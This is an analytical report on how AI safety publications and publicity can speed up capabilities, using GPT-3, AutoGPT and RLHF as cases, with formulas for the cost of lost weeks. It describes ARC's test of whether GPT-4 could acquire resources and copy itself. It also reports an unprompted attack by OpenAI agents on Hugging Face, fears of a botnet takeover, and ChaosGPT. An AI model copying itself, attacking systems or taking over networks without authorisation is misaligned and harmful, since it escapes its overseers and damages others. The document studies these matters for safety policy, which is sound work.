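A publication can bring capabilities forward even if every developer already knows the method it describes. A manager who has ignored an idea for two years may fund it after a respected lab reports good results. Students may choose the topic for their theses, and investors may start asking companies what they are doing about it. The date shifts calculated so far mostly leave out these effects, because they assume a developer who already has the idea and wants to use it.

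### Attention hazards and idea hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed instructions, such as the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Bostrom includes proof of possibility here, since demonstrating that something can be done makes others more likely to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already known. People who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and public discussion of the most dangerous ones shortens their search. Bostrom therefore thought it was a mistake to assume that discussing a published idea can do no further harm.

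AI developers also have to search, although most of them mean no harm. A lab has more ideas than it can afford to test on large models, and publicity affects which ones it tries first.

We measure an idea hazard by comparing publication with a world in which developers don't know the idea. We measure an attention hazard by comparing publication with a world in which the content is public but obscure, as step-by-step prompting was before Google's researchers wrote about it. Most papers create both hazards. If a lab shows that a known method works on a much larger model, for example, that result is new information, and only the rest of the paper's effect comes from attention.

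A paper can also make a topic respectable. Bostrom uses the term "signalling hazard" for risks from what people's actions reveal about them. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it could damage their reputations, and their sponsors may avoid it too. Bostrom worried that important research would go undone as a result. A paper from a well-known lab can remove this risk to reputations, which is good for neglected safety problems but less so for dangerous capabilities.

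### The publicity around GPT-3

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that accelerated the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. He considered both the amount of attention GPT-3 received and the belief that it was promising enough to copy or build on.

The GPT-3 case is useful because the technical content came out before most of the publicity. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper on 28 May. The company deliberately wrote the paper in a dull style and did not publish the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their peak until 11 July, then rose steeply as early users showed on Twitter what the model could do, and peaked in the week of 19 July. Toby Shevlane, a researcher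 who studied OpenAI's release decisions, collected about 63,000 tweets about GPT-3 from 12 to 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software.

It is harder to show that this excitement changed what leading labs did. One researcher told Cottier that other groups were already training larger models every few months, but that it "wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient". Cottier couldn't tell how much of his estimated six-month speed-up at DeepMind and Google came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, how much from the paper and how much from the later excitement. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so either the May paper or the July demonstrations could have influenced the decision.

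The July excitement probably mattered less at these two labs than Cottier's ranking suggests, since their researchers read technical papers and could learn about GPT-3 without Twitter. It more likely influenced people who controlled money but didn't follow the research. French research agencies later provided €3 million to train BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, gave EleutherAI free processors, partly to test its own hardware. Cottier counted such sponsorship as a separate factor, but sponsors had more reason to help once they had heard what these models could do. He also found that, in the West, sponsorship had only helped smaller groups catch up to where the leaders were in 2020, so it probably did little to advance the frontier.

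OpenAI considered these effects before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, describes the company's concern about "acceleration risk", which included racing between developers, lower safety standards and faster AI timelines. This was one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also asked forecasters what would reduce the risk, and they favoured a further six-month delay and a quieter launch. But the company noted that a quiet launch may achieve little when people can easily try a new capability for themselves. GPT-3's dull paper, for example, kept public interest low for only about seven weeks.

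### The safety test that inspired AutoGPT

The system card also described how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit safety organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at copying themselves.

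AutoGPT, an open-source program that appeared soon afterwards, also runs GPT-4 in a loop. The user sets a goal, and the model repeatedly lists tasks, puts them in order and carries them out, with access to the web and an external memory. In an online discussion of safety work that speeds up capabilities, one participant suggested that ARC's test might have inspired AutoGPT, but thought the test had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference because many people were already building similar tools. The participant also thought the benefits of ARC's work seemed strong.

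AutoGPT's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, had already confirmed the inspiration when he announced the program, then called EntrepreneurGPT, on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces his tweet, which says he was "Inspired by @jacksonfall and the tests carried out during the #GPT4 Risk assessment". So a safety evaluation did help start a capabilities project. The other inspiration was Jackson Fall, a graphic designer who, according to Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT*, asked GPT-4 to turn $100 into as much money as possible and followed its instructions.

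The best evidence of what would have happened without ARC's test is a similar program called BabyAGI. According to Fortune (2023), the Seattle venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup co-founder, in the style of HustleGPT, and tried to automate the whole process. In mid-April, both his program and AutoGPT were only a few weeks old. Fortune's account of how Nakajima got the idea doesn't mention ARC.

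The main components were available too. LangChain, an open-source tool for linking a series of prompts, had existed since October 2022. Adept AI had already raised $415 million, and Inflection AI $225 million, to build commercial assistants.

This makes "a few weeks" a reasonable upper estimate. The true figure could be zero, because HustleGPT alone might have been enough to inspire Richards. But BabyAGI may not have been fully independent, since Nakajima may also have heard about ARC's test.

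ARC's test described a way to turn GPT-4 into an agent and showed that experts took the possibility seriously enough to test it. It can't have been a proof of possibility, because GPT-4 failed. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often carry this risk. Bostrom similarly argued that, in defence, the better people identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

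AutoGPT owed most of its later fame to Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known researchers in AI. Richards's own demonstration, posted on 30 March, drew about 10,600 views in two weeks. On 2 April Karpathy described AutoGPTs as the next frontier of prompt engineering. The next day the project became the top trending one on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 12 April it had more than 33,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards* gives later figures of over 157,000 stars and more than 50,000 members in the project's online community.

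All this interest produced little useful work at first. Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AutoGPT*, found that the program had accomplished almost nothing, though there were reports that it was good at market research. It strayed off task, got stuck in loops and left work unfinished. Mowshowitz expected tinkering to improve it quickly, but some of its problems came from GPT-4 itself, which AutoGPT's users could not improve.

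### How replaceable attention is

Attention is often easier to replace than a technical result. If Karpathy had never seen AutoGPT, he might have promoted BabyAGI a week later. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became so widely hyped, describes a story that many people helped to build. Its main elements included alarm about the chatbot's uncanny side and a supposed battle between technology giants. Such a story doesn't depend on any one paper. People also have limited time, so some readers of a new result would otherwise have read about a different AI result and become just as interested in the field.

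Once a topic is widely known, one more mention adds little. The forum post *Auto-GPT* shared the program's description and explained that this no longer seemed like an information hazard, because AutoGPT was already all over the poster's YouTube feed. That reasoning is reasonable for an ordinary forum post, but it would have been a poor excuse for Karpathy's recommendation on 2 April. Although the code was public by then, his recommendation reached people who had never heard of AutoGPT and gave them a reason to take it seriously.

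A method works equally well whoever rediscovers it, but a demonstration persuades more people when it comes from a famous lab than from an unknown programmer. A safety team at a leading lab should therefore estimate both how soon others would have found its method and how soon someone of similar standing would have endorsed it. The second lag can be longer, as it was for step-by-step prompting.

### People and money multiplied by time

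Publicity seldom creates researchers or money that would never have come to AI. It usually brings them sooner, so the estimator needs to know both how many people or dollars moved and how much earlier they arrived. A simple formula for the lasting date shift is

*D*ₐ ≈ *s* × (*m*/*M*) × *τ*.

Here *m* is the number of people who arrive early, *M* is the number already in the field, *τ* is how much earlier they arrive, and *s* is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from their kind of work. The formula assumes that newcomers are as productive as everyone else. They are usually less productive, so the result is more likely to be too high than too low.

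Suppose that 1% of AutoGPT's 50,000 community members, or 500 people, did the equivalent of full-time AI research, and that ARC's test brought them in two weeks early. In a field of 5,000 researchers, with methods supplying 41% of growth as before, the shift is 0.41 × 10% × 14 days, or about 0.6 days. If there was a 50% chance that HustleGPT would have inspired Richards anyway, the expected shift is 0.3 days. Even if these newcomers were ten times as productive as a typical researcher, the expected shift would be about three days.

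The shift is much larger when people come in much earlier. If a publication brought in the same 500 people six months early, the shift would be about 7.5 days. So the estimator should spend more effort on finding out when people would otherwise have come than on counting everyone who starred a project.

For money, *m* and *M* can be annual spending. Suppose a demonstration persuades investors to begin spending $1 billion a year on experiments six months early, in a field that already spends $20 billion a year on them. If experiments set the pace of research, the lasting shift is 0.41 × 5% × six months, or 3.7 days.

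Money for larger training runs has a different effect. If it gives every developer 5% more training compute, it brings capabilities forward by up to 6.6 days at the growth rate of 15x a year used earlier. Like the direct shift from an early idea, this gain mostly ends once the money would have arrived anyway.

The attention effect is easy to count twice. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 includes both whatever DeepMind and Google learned from the paper and the push they got from its publicity, so an estimator who starts from his figure shouldn't add another shift for attention. Similarly, if investors provide money because a method has increased sales, that money should be counted under either the commercial effect or the attention effect, not both.

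### Attention in a much larger field

Some people who fund or run programmes that bring new talent into safety work argue that such work will accelerate AI much less in future, if at all, than it did in the past, because AI now attracts so much interest and money from elsewhere. This is right for newcomers. The $1 billion that moved capabilities forward by 3.7 days in the example would move them by only about nine hours if the field already spent $200 billion a year on experiments. Investors who have already put large sums into AI, especially since the boom after ChatGPT, also don't need to read a safety paper to know that the technology is promising.

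But attention can also redirect people who already work in the field, and this effect doesn't shrink as the field grows. Suppose a paper persuades 10% of researchers to move to a more promising topic six months early, and their work there is 30% more productive. That is like enlarging the field by 3% for six months, and it brings capabilities forward by about 2.2 days, whether the field has 5,000 researchers or 50,000.

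OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have strongly influenced the direction of research at rival labs, whether or not it attracted anyone new to AI. A safety team at a leading lab should worry more about influencing rivals in this way than about attracting investors. Publishing quietly may not help much, because the specialists most able to change direction will read even a dull paper carefully.

### Attention for safety research

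The same publicity can bring people and money to safety. Defenders of programmes that recruit safety researchers say that anyone who blames this work for speeding up AI companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. This reasoning applies to papers and demonstrations too. ARC's test may have helped inspire AutoGPT, but it also gave other researchers an early example of how to test a model for dangerous autonomy.

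AutoGPT drew attention to the dangers of AI. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Mowshowitz thought this partly answered the question of why an AI would ever want to destroy humanity, since people would tell it to. Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the venture capital firm Sequoia, suggested that the popularity of agents had probably done more to spread fears about AI than to bring superintelligence closer. This is an investor's impression, and he gave no figures. Fear also isn't the same as useful safety research, so the estimator should count the people and money that went into such research.

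Because safety is a much smaller field, it can gain more time from far fewer people. Suppose a demonstration brings 100 people into AI six months early, 95 to work on capabilities and five on safety. If there are 5,000 capabilities researchers, the 95 newcomers bring capabilities forward by about 1.4 days. If there are 250 safety researchers and their work accounts for all progress in safety, the other five bring safety forward by about 3.7 days.

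These two figures don't yet show that the demonstration did more good than harm, because a day of one may not be worth the same as a day of the other. A small field may also have too few experienced people to supervise newcomers, and some people who join for safety reasons later work on capabilities.

Safety organisations can better estimate the benefits of publicity by asking new staff what drew them to the work and when they would otherwise have applied. Outsiders seldom know as much about people who joined capabilities teams or managers who changed their plans after reading a paper. An estimator who counts only documented cases will therefore tend to overstate the benefits of publicity relative to its harms.

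## Putting a value on a few months

A team that expects its paper to bring advanced AI forward by a week still has to decide how bad that is. If a year's delay would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 to 5 percentage points, spread evenly over the year, then losing a week would raise the chance by about 0.02 to 0.1 points, and losing a month would raise it by about 0.08 to 0.4. The 1.8-month shift from the 1.5x idea would raise it by 0.15 to 0.75 points.

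These are small changes in the chance of a very large loss. If the catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people now alive, bringing capabilities forward by a week would add between 1.6 and 7.9 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the added probability). The 1 to 5 points are only an illustration, and people who disagree about AI risk would start from other figures. The calculation also treats every week as equally valuable.

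A formula for the damage helps to test that assumption. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes charging AI labs a fee equal to the harm they do when they speed each other up by cooperating. Following an earlier model, Kapelko assumes that after *τ* years of safety research the chance of deploying an AI system safely is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the rate at which safety research succeeds. Losing a short time Δ*τ* then raises the chance of failure by about *λe*^(−*λτ*)Δ*τ*, which is *λ* multiplied by the remaining risk, *e*^(−*λτ*), and by the time lost.

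With five years of research, the remaining risk is 78% at a slow rate of *λ* = 0.05 and 8% at a fast rate of 0.5. In both cases, further delay at that point lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points a year. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree on the value of a week's delay, because the pessimist's slower rate applies to a larger remaining risk.

For shifts of a few weeks, the straight line is accurate enough, because even at the fast rate each week is worth only about 1% less than the one before. The formula's weakness is that *λ* is constant, which implies that a week of safety research achieves as much with the models of 2018 as with the last models before dangerous ones.

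### Safety work that waits for better models

When AI systems arrive a week early, calendar-bound safety work loses a week because it takes a certain time whatever AI can do, while some other safety work loses nothing. Parliaments have to debate laws, new institutions have to hire and train people, and in some research each result depends on the one before. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a giant who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and AI to the much faster hobbits.

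Capability-bound work can't start until models are good enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans in every kind of thinking. But it gives two reasons to think that alignment research depends on frontier models. Results from weak systems may not carry over to powerful ones, and powerful systems may be able to do alignment research themselves, as OpenAI once planned. If better models come a week early, research waiting for them also starts a week early.

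Many projects fall between the two. Suppose a project needs a certain model and then 18 months of work, and has to finish before the first dangerous system appears. Its available time is the interval between the model and the dangerous system. If both arrive a week earlier, the project loses no time, but if only the dangerous system does, the project has a week less.

The same is true of laws that legislators take up only after an alarming event. If the event and the danger both come a week early, a law that takes three years to pass still has as much time as before. But any acceleration after the event leaves less time to pass the law before the danger arrives. A one-week shift can therefore do much more harm after the public has noticed a problem than before.

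Losing time for some of the institutional work matters even if alignment succeeds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that everything except alignment can wait for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. On this view, other preparations won't help if the superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, and if it is aligned, people can use it to do that work. But some of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list remain even if AI systems do what their users want. A small group could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a state could start a war to stop a rival from getting such an AI first. Any rules against this have to be in place beforehand.

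An estimator who thinks that half of safety work would happen earlier if the models arrived earlier can halve the value of a week, but only if the original value assumed that all the work was lost. Anyone who got 1 to 5 points by asking what a real year's delay would achieve has already made this adjustment.

### A week in 2018 and a week in 2026

Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, because people did so little work to reduce AI risk in any one week of 2018. This can look like a mistake, because if dangerous AI arrives a week early, the world seems to lose its last week of preparation, when far more people are working on the problem.

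Which week of work the safety field loses depends on what makes the field grow. Suppose safety researchers did one unit of useful work a week in 2018 and will do 100 a week just before the danger arrives. Suppose also that a piece of research in 2018 permanently moved AI forward by a week. If the field grows on its own schedule, it loses its last week of work, which is 100 units. If it grows in response to what models can do, its growth also comes a week early, so it still gets its 100-unit last week and loses only a week in 2018, which is one unit.

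So Christiano's claim depends on his view that the great majority of effective safety work will come when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. That is plausible for technical work, but the claim holds only if the field's effort follows the models almost completely. If even 10% of that effort grows on its own schedule, the loss is about 11 units, or eleven times what the field did in a week of 2018. Losing a week then probably did less harm than losing one now, but the difference is smaller than the small amount of work in 2018 suggests. Counting units also understates the value of early work, since someone who entered the field in 2018 may now supervise a whole team.

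Others would likely have found the ideas of 2018 by now, which is a separate reason for a low estimate. This reduces the date shift, not the value of each week.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly distinguishes early delay from late delay. He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, so studying their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He argued that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used the time to advance alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk.

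He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei gives no probability for the benefit. If "greatly reduce" meant a fall from 10% to 5% over 18 months, the benefit would be 3.3 percentage points a year, which is within the illustrative range. His estimate applies only if developers use the time well. A publication that takes away a month therefore does less harm if developers would have spent that month building the next model as usual.

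Both men also have a personal interest in the answer. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017 and persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first RLHF project, so each is judging how much harm came from progress he helped to make. Their shared reasoning about weak models is still sound, and it implies that bringing capabilities forward by a week does more harm now than it did then.

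### The value of a month during takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan calculates the value of a month from a model of AI progress. The model covers the takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs each put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. At those levels, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

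Keeping a powerful system in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the model, a year of safety research multiplies all later risk by about 0.36. Slower progress gives labs more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but they also spend longer there.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard *H*, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At racing speed, another month of delay removes 10.8% of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6% through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 8.3%, meaning *H* falls by 0.083. Since the chance of survival is 25%, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.25 × 8.3, or 2.1 percentage points. The next table gives the same conversion for slower takeoffs.

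| Situation in Gan's model | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe | Hazard removed by a further month | Fall in chance of catastrophe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| Separate labs, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% | 0.75% | 0.7 |
| One common limit on research | 69 | 6% | 0.25% | 0.2 |

The first months of delay are worth about ten times as much as the last. The best common limit that delays arrival by no more than a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, and the next 39 months of delay lower it by another 41 percentage points. A linear estimate therefore works for a shift of days or weeks but is poor for a delay of several years.

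At racing speed, 2.1 points a month is 25 points a year, five times the top of the illustrative range. Gan also reports a case where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% and a month is worth about 1.3 points. So a publication that shortens the takeoff itself may do several times more harm per week than one that only makes it start sooner. But progress during takeoff is fast, so the rest of the field would make up for a missing idea more quickly, and the same idea would save fewer weeks.

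Gan's result depends heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, whatever the models can do. The equations allow knowledge to grow faster with better models, but Gan doesn't use that option in the baseline. Without any safety learning, delay would only prolong exposure, and its value would be negative at every speed.

Gan's model also gives a value for *C* in Christiano's simple model, the harm of a month's capabilities progress relative to the good of a month's safety progress. In Gan's baseline, an extra month of safety knowledge at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 points, and a month of slower progress lowers it by 2.1, so *C* is about 0.7. But Gan also finds that when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs speed up and lose 26–34% of the gain. If they responded the same way to extra safety knowledge, *C* would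 be close to 1. *C* could be much higher only if delay provided something besides technical safety research, such as time to pass laws. The model leaves out such benefits.

### Slower now, faster later

The overhang argument is that a delay today may do more harm than good. Christiano gave two versions of it in defence of RLHF. The first is that if developers avoid methods that make models useful, people will underestimate what those models can do, and change will be more abrupt when they find out. The second is that if investors spend less now, they will have more room to increase spending quickly later. He thought it significantly better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily can't suddenly multiply its spending.

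A delay can do harm. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away and the last 24 months are the most useful for safety, because researchers then have nearly dangerous systems to study. Holding back a method slows progress early on, but developers later make up part of the lost time.

| | Method published | Method held back |
|---|---|---|
| Early period (months) | 36 | 45 |
| Last period (months) | 24 | 18 |
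| Total (months) | 60 | 63 |

Holding back gains nine early months and loses six late ones. If a late month is worth more than 1.5 early ones, holding back leaves the world worse off, even though the danger arrives three months later. This is a serious possibility for anyone who agrees with Christiano that most effective safety work happens late.

The more completely the field catches up, the less of the delay remains. If the last period shrank only from 24 to 22 months, holding back would do harm only if a late month were worth more than 4.5 early ones. Christiano thought these effects would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

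Hardware is another source of overhang. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) lists hardware overhang, along with war, as a factor that could increase the risk from AI. If chips keep improving while methods stand still, a later method can use a large stock of hardware at once. But chip production depends on demand. When AI products earn less, developers order fewer chips and manufacturers build fewer factories, so a slowdown in methods may leave a smaller stock than a simple extrapolation suggests.

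Gan's model includes a strong form of this effect, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. When labs cut the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 25%, the takeoff lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1. The delay still reduces risk, because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. But Christiano mainly worries that people will be unprepared for abrupt change, and the model can't be used to test that. In the model, a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than a gradual one only because labs have had less time to learn.

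The overhang argument is much weaker once the last period has begun, because there is no later, more valuable period to protect. If Amodei is right that current models are already good enough for the most useful safety work, slowing down now adds time to the period Christiano wanted to protect. The argument may therefore be a poor reason to publish a capability-raising method in 2026, even if it was a good reason to publish RLHF in 2017.

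### What a leader can do with a lead

A lead gives extra time to one developer alone. The leader can test a finished model for longer, train it again if something is wrong, or have it work on alignment before using it to build a successor. It can also choose a safer but slower method. It can stay in first place while doing this, as long as the total delay doesn't exceed its lead.

A general delay gives everyone more time, including followers, outside researchers and governments, while a lead gives only the leader the option to wait, and the leader may prefer to extend its advantage. Suppose a leader would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and a follower in month 18. If the leader waits three months, it arrives in month 15 and the follower still arrives in month 18, no better prepared than before. If both are delayed by three months, they arrive in months 15 and 21, and the leader keeps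 its six-month lead.

Using up a lead also lowers a lab's chance of winning. In Gan's model the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab six months ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 44% chance of winning. If it gives up the whole lead, its chance falls to 33%.

One lab also achieves only a limited amount by waiting. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common limit would bring. We can use this to estimate roughly how much harm a lost lead does. If a paper shortens a leader's advantage by two months, and there was a 30% chance that the leader would have used them for safety, the expected loss is 0.6 months of one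 lab's restraint. Because one lab's restraint is worth 27% as much as a common limit, this loss is about as bad as losing five days of general delay. The labs in Gan's model start level, so the figure could be too low for a lab that is well ahead and has the most dangerous system.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes a responsible company can raise its rivals' standards, and can do so more effectively when it is ahead, but he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its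 allies. He wants democratic countries to slow down together while keeping their joint lead.

Anthropic has offered to use only a small amount of its lead. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate, optimistically assuming that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods add up to 12 weeks. Even if they delayed the whole field, they would be worth only 0.2 to 1.2 points at the illustrative rate, and a delay at one company is worth less. Anthropic describes the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step.

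Not everyone should want to protect a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI would be able to dominate the others, and argue that trying to be first increases the danger for everyone, including the likely winner. If a lead did let its holder dominate, people who fear one company or state gaining too much power would have reason to prefer a smaller lead.

Gan also gives an argument for publishing. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common limit, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. A single safety paper falls far short of this, because rivals keep most of their work private. Gan also notes that some of the competition returns when labs publish late, and that published findings reach foreign rivals.

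### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI can also do harm, which this report has not counted so far. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people with such a disease, a delay of a few months can matter as much as any catastrophe.

About 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 million a week. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. If that delay also cut the chance of catastrophe by the illustrative 1 to 5 percentage points, it would save 82 to 410 million lives in expectation, or roughly 3 to 14 times as many. The lives lost and saved would be equal if the cut were 0.37 points. Someone who thinks nearly all safety work depends on progress in the models could reasonably put the true figure below that, and should then welcome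 a small acceleration.

McAleese points out that delay also prolongs other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, because superintelligent AI could reduce most existential risks. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others. If the other risks came to 0.1% a year and AI would remove them all, an estimator would subtract 0.1 percentage points from the value of a year's delay. That is a small correction if the year is otherwise worth 5 points, but a tenth of the value if it is worth 1.

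Several formal models weigh such benefits against the risk. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws the value of human life over time as a curve. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) uses such curves to examine what happens if all progress happens a year earlier.

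The value of advancing progress by a year depends on how humanity ends. If the date is fixed, for example by the death of the sun, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final period. If progress causes the end, for example through a technology that destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose an early year without gaining a later one. The quiet week of 2018 is lost in the same way when the safety field follows the models.

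The essay takes no position on which kind of end is more likely, and it considers all kinds of progress advancing together. Research that advances only AI can change both how likely a catastrophe is and when it comes. The timing matters much less than the likelihood. If catastrophe were certain and came a week early, everyone alive would lose one week of life, whereas the value put on a week here measures an added chance of losing everything that would have followed.

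In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People should stop using it when a year of life becomes worth more than ten times a year's consumption, a threshold found by dividing the growth rate by the annual risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, that ratio takes 40 years to reach ten, and people should accept a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. When AI also extends lives, the acceptable risk rises sharply, even if wellbeing has a limit.

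Jones shows how much depends on the value of becoming very rich, but his simplest model can't be used to value a week's delay. In that model, the yearly risk stays at 1% however long people wait, so they learn nothing about safety by waiting.

Bostrom does allow for such learning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts mainly the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. On those numbers, building it now is better than never building it, even at a 97% risk of catastrophe, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

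High stakes don't always favour building advanced AI sooner. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than that. For many assumptions about how quickly safety improves, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability fast and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. On this view, a paper that shortens the early stages by a month could benefit people alive today, while one that takes a month from the final pause could be very harmful.

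## A full estimate: human-feedback training and the chatbot boom

RLHF is a good case for working through the whole method because people have already estimated how far it brought AI capabilities forward. Their estimates range from a few days, for one researcher's early work, to 16 weeks, for the release of ChatGPT. The estimates differ mostly because of a handful of assumptions, and we can test some of these against the historical record.

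### From backflips to ChatGPT

Training on human preferences began outside safety research. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues published methods that learned a reward function from people's choices and then trained a program to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes its algorithm as taking the same basic approach, and cites related work going back to 2009. It made the approach work on much harder problems. A person compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

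Christiano had first written about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into serious difficulties, and he mainly wanted to study those. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later. The 2017 project, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, answered that objection. The paper mentions concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. It also says a solution could extend the reach of machine learning, so the team knew the method might make AI more useful.

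In mid-2017 Christiano tried a prototype with language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving's team finished its first language project in 2019. By the end of a follow-up project on summarising text in 2020, Christiano thought the method seemed ready to use in products. Other groups were doing related work. Ouyang and colleagues list nine papers from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward for tasks such as translation, dialogue and story writing.

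Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT, its family of instruction-following models, was now its default for developers, and called RLHF "an existing technique". The research paper followed in March and described the work as part of a programme for aligning AI, including systems more capable than people, with human intentions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

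The idea was therefore quite replaceable, since other people had published versions of it before 2017 and were trying it on language by 2018. There is much less evidence that anyone else was about to use it to build a general assistant. Anthropic was one candidate, and DeepMind, which Habryka overlooked, was another. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving worked on Sparrow too, so both labs employed people who had started OpenAI's work.

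### How good was the substitute?

Christiano's case depends on supervised fine-tuning working nearly as well as RLHF. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) tested this by asking contractors to compare outputs from supervised and RLHF versions of the largest GPT-3 model. The contractors preferred the RLHF version to the supervised one 73% of the time, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time.

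To estimate supervised training's share of the improvement, we can convert each percentage *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the scale the reward model uses for preferences. The RLHF model is 1.73 above GPT-3 and 1.02 above the supervised model. That puts the supervised model 0.72 above GPT-3, or about 40% of the total improvement. This figure is rough, because the same arithmetic gives a good prompt about half of the improvement, even though the contractors overall rated prompting below supervised training.

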